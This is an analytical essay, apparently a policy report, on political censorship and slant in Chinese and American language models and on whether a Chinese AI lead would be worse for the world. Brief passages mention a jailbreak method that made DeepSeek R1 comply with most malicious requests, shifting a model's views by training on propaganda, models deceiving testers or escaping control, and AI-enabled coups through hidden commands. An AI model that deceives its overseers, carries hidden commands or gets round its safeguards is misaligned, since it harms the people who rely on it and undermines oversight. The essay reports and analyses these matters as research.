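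The pass marks come from the standard's February 2024 predecessor, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions from a list that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95 per cent of them. Another 300 come from a list that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those.

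So with 300 questions from each list, a model can wrongly answer up to 15 and wrongly refuse up to 15 and still pass. Because refusals are limited, a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse to answer whenever someone mentions Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the permitted subjects acceptably.

The government also checks models after launch. Pan and Xu report that CAC teams have audited how models answer politically sensitive questions, and that a campaign from April to July 2025 pushed companies to change their systems. Afterwards, the CAC announced that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking sensitive content. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of the current standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies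 compete so hard and release models so quickly.

### What remains in a downloaded copy

Politics can enter a model through the text it learns from, the post-training that shapes its answers, or the filters around the finished service. Someone who downloads the weights gets the results of all the training but not the developer's filters.

Filters are the easiest to notice. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 through the company's own servers, and four of the topics produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, got errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max on questions as simple as the date of Taiwan's National Day. Pan and Xu found services that ended and deleted entire conversations. A ministry running its own copy of a Chinese model would have none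 of these filters unless it installed them.

The effects of post-training do survive, because it changes the model's weights. Ko cites research by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. Further training can remove some of the censorship, and Perplexity, an American search company, has offered a version of DeepSeek with fewer restrictions.

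What a model learned in pre-training also stays in the weights and is harder to change. Nobody can find the weights that came from one newspaper and delete them without risking damage to the rest. Censorship also leaves gaps in what a model can learn. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have removed most accounts of protests from the Chinese internet, so a model trained mainly on Chinese websites may lack information about them. Removing the model's refusals wouldn't fill that gap, so the buyer would have to supply the missing history.

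### Refusing, leaving out and reframing

Pan and Xu's study, published in the peer-reviewed journal PNAS Nexus, gives the clearest evidence of refusals. They put each of 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models 100 times. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Baidu's 32 per cent and ChatGLM, an early model from what is now Z.ai, 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died as a prisoner of the Chinese state, as a Japanese scientist.

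Pan and Xu checked whether the Chinese models did worse because they were less capable or had learned from different texts. If the texts were the cause, the models should have refused much less often in English, but switching language made far less difference than switching from a Chinese to an American model. If the models were just less capable, they should have failed on milder questions too, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM may have refused least because it was released before the 2023 measures took effect, although its origins in a university may also explain this.

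Pan and Xu say that their study cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. The rules are still the most likely explanation, since the law requires this censorship, officials audit companies for it, and the models refuse on the subjects it covers. A bigger limitation is that three of the four Chinese models date from 2023. The questions were also chosen to be sensitive, so there is no reason to expect DeepSeek to refuse a third of a ministry's ordinary requests. It may still refuse some unexpectedly, as when it declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, perhaps because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

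Qiu and colleagues found far fewer refusals than Pan and Xu when they asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics censored in China. Only 12 topics, or 1.9 per cent, produced an error or a blank reply. Much of the difference is probably because Pan and Xu also counted replies in which the model politely said it could not answer.

The researchers mainly studied what DeepSeek-R1 left out. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. For 72 topics, or 11.1 per cent, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the question and the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 control topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. The measure is crude, because an answer can discuss a protest without using the expected word. The controls were also few and none concerned China, so the comparison does not separate sensitive Chinese subjects from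 Chinese subjects in general. But in some examples, pages of relevant reasoning are followed by an answer about something else, which is hard to explain except as omission.

Another concern, besides open censorship, is that official views might slip into a model's answers about ordinary subjects. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, tested this with 1,200 questions. They turned news stories in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, into general questions by removing the names, dates and places. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers became a question about the wider effects of corporate downsizing. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Traditional Chinese, in the Simplified Chinese used on the mainland, and in English.

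| Language of the question | Chinese state propaganda: DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese state propaganda: o3-mini-high | Anti-American: DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-American: o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

The propaganda figures depended more on the language of the question than on the model. In English, the propaganda label applied to one of DeepSeek's 1,200 answers and two of OpenAI's. For questions about international relations in Simplified Chinese, it applied to 23 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 17 per cent of OpenAI's. The hostility to America, however, appeared only in DeepSeek's answers.

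The study used one OpenAI model to write and translate the questions and another, GPT-4o, to score all 7,200 answers, including those from another OpenAI model. GPT-4o labelled an answer as propaganda if it showed even a faint trace of any one of five features. One person checked 210 of the scores and disagreed with about a fifth of the propaganda labels in the DeepSeek sample. Most of the researchers work for Taiwan AI Labs, which tracks Chinese influence campaigns. The difference between languages is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain, but they might explain the gap of two percentage points between the models in Simplified Chinese.

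Chinese models differ most clearly from American ones on Taiwan, though the best-known test exaggerates how cleanly the subject divides them. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions in Traditional Chinese and the same ten in English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?" All six Chinese models failed, but so did nine of the eleven American and French ones, because passing required a perfect score in both languages. The two that passed were both from OpenAI.

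DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max scored 0 in both Chinese and English, and R1's reasoning included the claim that Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China since ancient times. Most American models scored between 8 and 10. But Grok 3 scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English, the same as the Chinese model MiniMax M2, and the French model Mistral Large 3 scored lower than both. The test measures agreement with Taiwan's position as well as accuracy, because to pass a question a model also had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of Taiwan, which most governments do not formally recognise as a state.

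Ko also noticed that DeepSeek's chat model scored 5 in Chinese and 1 in English, and suggested that its makers might have tuned it to spread propaganda abroad. This suggestion rests on four questions. Ko's statistical test gives a chance of just under 5 per cent for a result this lopsided, but an exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better, gives 12.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern using many more questions.

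The most worrying trend appears in models that read images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese and two Western models on 200 political pictures, along with altered pictures and text-only questions. All nine were open-weight models without an outside filter, so a buyer's copy would show the same behaviour. The researchers looked for answers that advanced the Chinese government's account. One model described the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade, and another called a detention camp in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

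The change was clearest across four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The share of slanted answers rose from 4.8 to 7.2, then 21.4 and then 33 per cent, while refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 per cent. A user notices a refusal and can look elsewhere, but may well believe a fluent, slanted answer. An automatic search for refusal phrases found only 4.6 per cent of the slanted answers, so a buyer who tests a model by counting refusals could conclude that censorship is disappearing.

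China's testing standard may have encouraged this, since it penalises both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals. Yang and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and there are others. The newer Qwen models write answers about four times as long, which leaves more room for slanted phrases. The models also differ in size and, in one case, basic design, and they come from one company.

Deciding what counts as slanted is also difficult. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every answer. Claude rated 12.9 per cent of the Chinese models' answers as slanted, and 4 per cent of the Western models'. With only two Western models to compare, that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Three human experts checked a sample of 200 answers and agreed with one another only weakly about slant. The AI judges missed more than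 half of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates could be higher.

### State media in American models

The Chinese government also influences models that it has no power to regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, Nature, 2026) searched a large public collection of training texts for passages that matched newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts, or articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched.

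A developer could not solve this by blocking a few websites. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text across the internet.

American developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave the developers' models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media and asked for the next ten. GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, which suggests that their training data included those phrases. Those models are now old, but Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the test on current ones and found substantially higher rates.

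The researchers tested whether such texts change what a model says by giving extra training to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same subjects had a weaker effect. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

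Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text beforehand, so the articles may have affected it more than they would a large commercial model. But commercial models also favour China's government more in Chinese than in English, as expected. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, without knowing which was which, and picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. When an AI model did the judging, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much.

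People writing in Chinese might be warmer about China than people writing in English, even without propaganda. To address this, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models' answers about its government tended to be in that country's language. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain by national pride alone, since people in countries with a free press are proud of their countries too.

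Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed to state media's influence on AI models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, estimates that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur, the language of a persecuted minority in western China. Models that search the web for answers are also affected, because they can find the same articles there.

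For a buyer, a model's nationality is therefore a poor substitute for testing. A foreign ministry that switched from a Chinese model to an American one could see a clear improvement in answers about Taiwan when working in English, but some of the slant would remain if its staff asked questions in Chinese.

### Twenty models and two surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides contrary evidence. It tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys that people in both countries had already answered. The first has 36 statements about morality, such as that children should learn to be loyal to their country, and about 500 people in each country had answered it. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, abortion or terrorism can be justified, which more than 2,000 people in each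 country had answered. Each model took both surveys in English and in Chinese, with instructions to answer as an American, as a Chinese person or as nobody in particular, and repeated each combination of language and instruction 20 times.

The researchers then compared each model's pattern of high and low ratings with those of the human participants. Every model resembled the Americans more than the Chinese. Being made in China made no detectable difference on the moral statements, at least when the model was not told to imitate a nationality. On the World Values Survey, it made a difference only about a tenth the size of the overall tilt towards Americans. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also changed the answers only slightly.

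Much of the tilt came from a few subjects. The models and the Americans put more weight on caring for others and avoiding harm than the Chinese participants did. Both were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were if anything slightly more liberal than the American ones.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Chinese models have Chinese values in general. The result holds across models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Baidu and others, and the usual ways of steering them barely changed it. The weaknesses are mostly in what the surveys cover. Five models, three of them American, refused some of the World Values Survey questions every time, so the main comparison on that survey covers 15 models rather than 20. The moral survey also separates the two nations imperfectly. The average Chinese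 answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, but the models' tilt was much larger.

The most important omission is the survey's questions about political systems, which the researchers left out because there were no Chinese responses to compare with. They therefore measured personal morality but not governance values such as free speech, accountability or one-party rule, which are what most people in Washington mean by American values in AI.

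Both sets of findings can be true because political post-training changes a model's answers on only a limited list of subjects. Most of a model's outlook comes from a vast amount of text, about half of it in English, judging by the web, and from training methods that American laboratories helped to establish. Developers often train models to be "helpful, honest and harmless", which could push them towards the American emphasis on avoiding harm. If some Chinese developers trained on American models' answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic allege, they would have copied some of this outlook too. A Chinese company has little reason to spend money changing a model's opinions on subjects like divorce, because regulators set no targets for them as they do for political topics such as Tiananmen Square.

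National differences return when researchers ask models about politicians rather than morals. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures, and finds that the ratings depend on both the model's region and the language of the question. It also warns that these two effects are hard to separate, because a model has usually learned more from its own region's language.

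Haslett and colleagues conclude that AI may become a new way to export American liberal norms. It could, but a model can take a liberal view of homosexuality and still refuse to discuss a jailed dissident. A government would find little difference between suppliers on social liberalism but a large one on censorship, so how much the choice matters depends on which of the two it worries about.

### American models by the same standard

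American models are not neutral either. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) cites a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 people, both Republicans and Democrats, judged answers from 24 models and saw a liberal lean in all of them. These perceptions may be wrong, since a correct answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes it, but agreement across parties makes them more credible. The lean may also affect voters. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which five exchanges with a chatbot shifted undecided American voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points.

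Chen's own measurements deserve less weight. Chen, writing from a Californian high school, gave 300 political questions to OpenAI's o1, two Claude models and three DeepSeek models, and used automatic classifiers to place the answers on a political map. The classifiers rated all six models as both liberal and authoritarian. The authoritarian label is doubtful, because many of the questions concerned countries such as China and Russia, and a classifier may mistakenly label a description of an authoritarian government as support for one.

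This liberal lean isn't specifically American. Ko cites a study of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, most of which leaned left or centre-left. That fits the survey results and suggests that the lean comes largely from shared texts and training methods rather than from anyone's orders.

Some cases do stem from a company's decisions. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. The inaccuracies apparently arose because Google had pushed too hard for diversity. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Musk had made similar claims, but xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That July, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts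 before answering a controversial question, and xAI changed the chatbot's instructions again.

An owner who can do this has the same technical power over a model as a Chinese regulator. But no American law required Google or xAI to take a political line, and customers could switch to a competitor with different views. In China, every public chatbot has to follow the same list. A July 2025 presidential order does require US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but it doesn't apply to what companies offer the public.

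The comparison is also lopsided because most researchers have tested for Chinese censorship. All of Pan and Xu's questions were about Chinese politics, so the American models' low refusal rates show only that they will discuss subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. A fair comparison would also include questions that embarrass the US government, the American developers or their owners. An American model would probably answer most of them, since the facts are common in its training data and no law forbids answering, but that is a guess until someone runs the test at the same scale.

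### From answers to actions

These studies also go out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months. None of the researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026. Their results are a good reason to test it for censorship, but they don't show how much it censors.

The larger uncertainty is how models act as agents. The studies measured models' written answers to questions, and the values surveys collected only a single number for each item. People often act differently from how they answer surveys, and there is no good reason to assume that models are more consistent. A model that calls Taiwan a province of China might still book a minister's flight to Taipei without trouble. Another might answer every question about Taiwan fairly but leave Taiwanese newspapers out of a press summary because it had learned to treat them as unreliable.

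A test of DeepSeek-R1's coding suggests that political training can have effects that surveys would not reveal. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 per cent of the programs it asked the model to write had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27 per cent when CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such flaws, did not establish the cause. Its researchers thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of training the model to react badly to certain words than deliberate sabotage.

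A buyer could run the same kind of check on an agent by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in a politically sensitive detail, such as a supplier in Taipei instead of Osaka. The buyer would then compare which sources the agent used, what it left out and how well it did each task. The buyer should also include pairs that might expose an American developer's interests, for instance by asking the agent to compare that developer's products with a competitor's.

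## Would the world be worse off if China led in AI?

If the people who build powerful AI can control it, a Chinese lead would probably be worse for the world than an American one, because no court, newspaper or election could stop China's rulers from misusing it. The difference is smaller than most advocates of an American lead suggest, because an American president or company could also misuse the technology, and an American lead of a year or two would not free anyone in China. If nobody can control powerful AI, how carefully it is developed matters more than which country develops it.

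### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy and peace by itself. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, made a more military version of the argument the same year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. The fullest statement is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. They all have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Put together, their argument runs like this:

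1. The country with the most capable AI will gain great power over other countries and over its own people.
2. That country's political system will decide how it uses the power.
3. An authoritarian government will use it worse than a democratic one, for example to find and silence its critics.
4. The result may last, because AI could make a ruler impossible to remove or a lead impossible to close.

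Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying its models' answers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, most of the world uses them, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington has failed to act. Chinese models trail by only a few months, the Chinese state puts them to use faster, its hackers have got into more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres serve much of the developing world.

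In the bad scenario, the gap is a few months, which is roughly what it is today, so the scenario is largely the present continued for two years. The paper leaves out a future in which tighter controls fail to widen the gap, and one in which the United States gets its lead and then abuses it. Without those cases, a reader can't tell how much the recommended policy would help.

### Could a lead in AI defeat a nuclear power?

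Anthropic expects the contest to continue and warns against imagining a finish line, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the leader to win a decisive strategic advantage. He cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's.

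Iraq had no nuclear weapons, while China has more than 600 warheads. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He points out that Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles that Iran launched in 2024. But at that rate, six of 600 nuclear warheads would still get through.

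James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a disarming strike would be unlikely to work. It would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time.

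The other side would also respond. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Fearon concludes that even a country with superintelligence and a far larger economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. The United States has about 14 times North Korea's population and thousands more warheads, but has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

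Amodei replies in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He argues that powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. He accepts that none of this may be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

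Fearon has the better argument about a disarming strike, because the weapons Aschenbrenner describes would have to work almost perfectly the first time. Fearon's answer to conquest by persuasion is weaker, and he admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he points out that if AI can do anything we care to imagine, we couldn't trust our own government with it either.

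Nuclear deterrence protects only countries that have the bomb or a reliable ally with one. Fearon expects AI to help its early users take territory from everyone else, and mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So a Chinese lead could be a disaster for Taiwan even if China never came close to ruling the world.

The effect of a Chinese lead also depends on how quickly a government can put a new AI capability to use. Anthropic says this could happen within weeks. Fearon expects long delays, because even a brilliant drone design needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Such delays are more likely for weapons than for software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into attacks, went to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could repair their products first.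 The makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack systems before anyone repaired them.

This is the best evidence that a lead of a few months can matter, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence or world domination. The advantage was temporary, though, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once people have fixed it. The lead also looked threatening to one Chinese security analyst, whom Anthropic quotes comparing the model to an automatic Gatling gun in an opponent's hands while China was still sharpening swords.

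### What the Chinese government already does with AI

Evidence on how the Chinese state uses AI is much better than evidence on superintelligence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the government keep control by comparing records of unrest with what local governments bought. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the four economists catalogued 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly 3 million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Three of them also worked on the study of guidance funds that produced the $184 billion figure.

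MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* reports that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also stimulated innovation that reached private customers, making the country more innovative. This counts against the old hope that repressive governments will fall behind in technology.

The unrest data behind this finding come from a database of news reports, so better censorship could make protests seem to disappear. The finding is also limited to facial recognition, which is far simpler than a frontier model. Police can use it to identify who attended a protest, but it can't persuade anyone, and officers still have to make the arrests.

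Xinjiang, home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs in western China, has the worst record of repression. Anthropic says that security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale "that humans alone could not achieve". Anthropic has an interest in this claim, but independent evidence supports much of it. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app used by Xinjiang's police and found that it flagged people for investigation for behaviour such as using too much electricity. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the mass detentions there may amount to crimes against humanity.

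The system still relied heavily on people. Through the same app, it sent officers to question those it had flagged, and the officers typed in what they found. AI seems to have made each officer more effective without replacing many of them.

Anthropic also says that exports of Chinese surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. A separate paper on trade by the *AI-tocracy* economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. This doesn't prove that Chinese equipment made the buyers more repressive, since a government already planning a crackdown would want to buy it.

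American police use facial recognition too. But San Francisco's elected board of supervisors banned the city's police from using it in 2019, while residents of Xinjiang had no comparable way to stop their police from using it. So the political system affects how officials use similar technology.

### Ruling without enforcers

A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs informers to identify the organisers, police to make arrests and soldiers willing to shoot. Any of them may refuse, warn the protesters or change sides. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other officers to do it. Xu's refusal did not save the protesters, but a ruler who relies on human enforcers has to worry that more of the army will refuse next time.

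Amodei thinks AI could remove this limit. A model that reads everyone's messages could list those who disagree with the government, even if they never say so openly, and spot a group forming before its members knew how many they were. Armed drones or robots could then do the work of the police. Aschenbrenner adds that a single leader could control such a force and program it to be "perfectly obedient", which would end the risk of coups and popular uprisings. This is called lock-in, meaning that nobody can undo a ruler's power.

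AI surveillance of a whole population is much closer to being practical than robot policing. Today's language models can sort through messages for signs of dissent, and enough computing power would let a government do this for everyone in the country. Replacing an army would take millions of reliable robots, which no country has. Until one does, a ruler would know more about opponents but would still need people to arrest them.

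Such a regime also might not be permanent. The ruler would grow old, and rivals would fight over who controlled the machines next. A leader who relied on a drone army would depend on the few engineers able to change its instructions, and one of them could insert a hidden command. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a "snap coup", in which whoever controls the AI suddenly takes over the state. The coup might only replace one dictator with another. But no government has ever ruled this way, so we have no historical evidence of how long one would last.

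An American lead would not prevent any of this inside China, which is the larger problem for the argument. A government doesn't need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets the abilities of 2028's American models in 2029 or 2030. Amodei acknowledges that several rival powers could each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. The argument would therefore have to show that the extra time could be used for something else.

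In 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build a military advantage and share AI's benefits with countries that joined, so that its opponents would eventually do better to give up the contest. He also hoped that AI services which dictators couldn't block would help dissidents organise, and he described the best outcome as an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposed offering China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs" if it accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence. That bargain might keep Taiwan free, but it wouldn't help Chinese dissidents.

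### An American president with the same machines

The argument about enforcers applies to the United States as well as China. American soldiers swear to defend the Constitution, and a president who wanted to stay in power illegally would need many of them to break that oath. A drone army that obeyed only the president would remove that obstacle, as would AI systems that ran government offices and were secretly loyal to one person. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe both dangers in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, and warn that company executives, as well as officials, could exploit them.

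Amodei largely agrees. He ranks those who might use AI to seize power by how much they worry him, and puts democracies second, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other undemocratic governments with large data centres. He puts AI companies fourth, which he calls "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. He includes democracies because AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get round its usual safeguards, some of which are already weakening.

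Defenders of an American lead can reply that an American president seeking unchecked power would have to defeat courts, state governments, newspapers, an opposition party and several competing AI companies, while China's leader already faces no organised opposition. Aschenbrenner says more generally that he wants democracies to lead because he doesn't know which values are right, and he trusts a system that can discover its mistakes and change course. One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 online discussion, argues that Americans will get a few elections in which to change direction before the future is fixed, while Chinese citizens may get none.

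This is a good reason to prefer the American system, but it assumes that the system has time to work. Courts can take years, and presidential elections are four years apart. If AI improves as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, a president could gain the decisive tools between elections. Rapid progress would make democracy's slow corrections less useful, so his forecast weakens his argument for the American system. That argument would depend heavily on limits that the United States adopted beforehand.

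### How it looks from a third country

Most of the world's people can't vote in either the US or China. The person who started that online discussion is neither American nor Chinese, and asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's leadership. American courts and elections mainly protect Americans. The US government's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's newest models applied to foreign nationals, who had no vote on it. In 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. AI that could search every bank transfer would make it easy to extend such penalties to less prominent critics.

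Someone in a country that the United States has bombed, invaded or sanctioned could reasonably fear an American lead more than a Chinese one. They may also care more about who would share the wealth from AI. Some people expect China to spread the gains more evenly, because the benefits of American productivity growth have gone largely to the rich. Others answer that China's leader, Xi Jinping, is hostile to what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and the military.

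China's treatment of foreigners is not reassuring, though. Its government threatens to take Taiwan by force and has crushed the freedoms it promised to Hong Kong. Aschenbrenner notes that its police have summoned families in China because a child abroad attended a protest. American voters, reporters and courts also sometimes restrain their government's conduct overseas, though late and unreliably, while Chinese citizens have far less power to restrain theirs.

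The answer depends partly on where a person lives. A Chinese lead would almost certainly be worse for people in Taiwan or Japan, but it might not be for people in Iran or Cuba. In Gallup polling around the world, more people disapproved than approved of each country, so many people would doubt that humanity would be safer with either of them in charge.

### Would a party that fears losing control stop sooner?

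Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, has raised the possibility that the Communist Party might not tolerate a superintelligent system it couldn't control. The party is preoccupied with keeping power and already suppresses independent churches and trade unions, and such a system would be a rival. On this view, the party's worst trait becomes useful, because the more it cares about control, the sooner it would switch off a dangerous system.

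The Chinese Communist Party has shown it will accept economic costs for other goals, as when it campaigned against internet companies in 2021 and discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. It has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and its inspectors already check public AI services. American developers, by contrast, ignored a widely signed 2023 letter asking them to pause work on more powerful models for six months.

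A government can act on a danger only if someone reports it, and authoritarian systems punish people who report bad news. The Soviet officials who ran Chernobyl had strong reasons to fear a nuclear accident, but they still hid problems from one another. In China, an engineer who noticed a model deceiving its testers would have to tell a superior in private and hope the superior passed the warning on. An American engineer could also go to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress.

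Chinese regulators may also be focusing on the wrong risk. They have years of practice at catching models that give forbidden answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, but a model liable to escape human control might still pass those checks. Public evidence suggests that Chinese companies do less testing for other risks. Anthropic reports that, as of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common method of bypassing models' safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

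Those figures mostly concern criminals misusing a model, so they are little evidence of whether the model itself might resist control. Laboratories may also test more than they publish. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that China's fear of losing control has already produced more careful developers.

Shih is right about the motive, and the Chinese state could act quickly once it was convinced. But Washington can also move fast, as it did in June when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from customers with a single letter, though over a much smaller danger. It matters more which government would recognise a dangerous system in time, and the freedom to speak publicly gives the United States a large advantage in doing so. That advantage would be smaller if American companies kept their strongest models secret and stopped employees from talking about them.

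### Jensen Huang's answer

In an interview on CNN (2025), Fareed Zakaria compared AI to electricity, which the Soviet Union used even though Edison had helped to develop it. He asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether it mattered who was first in AI. "I think in the final analysis, I don't think it does," Huang said, although he wanted America to aim to be the best. He pointed to DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that people around the world had downloaded, and said that anyone who found something dangerous in it could train it out.

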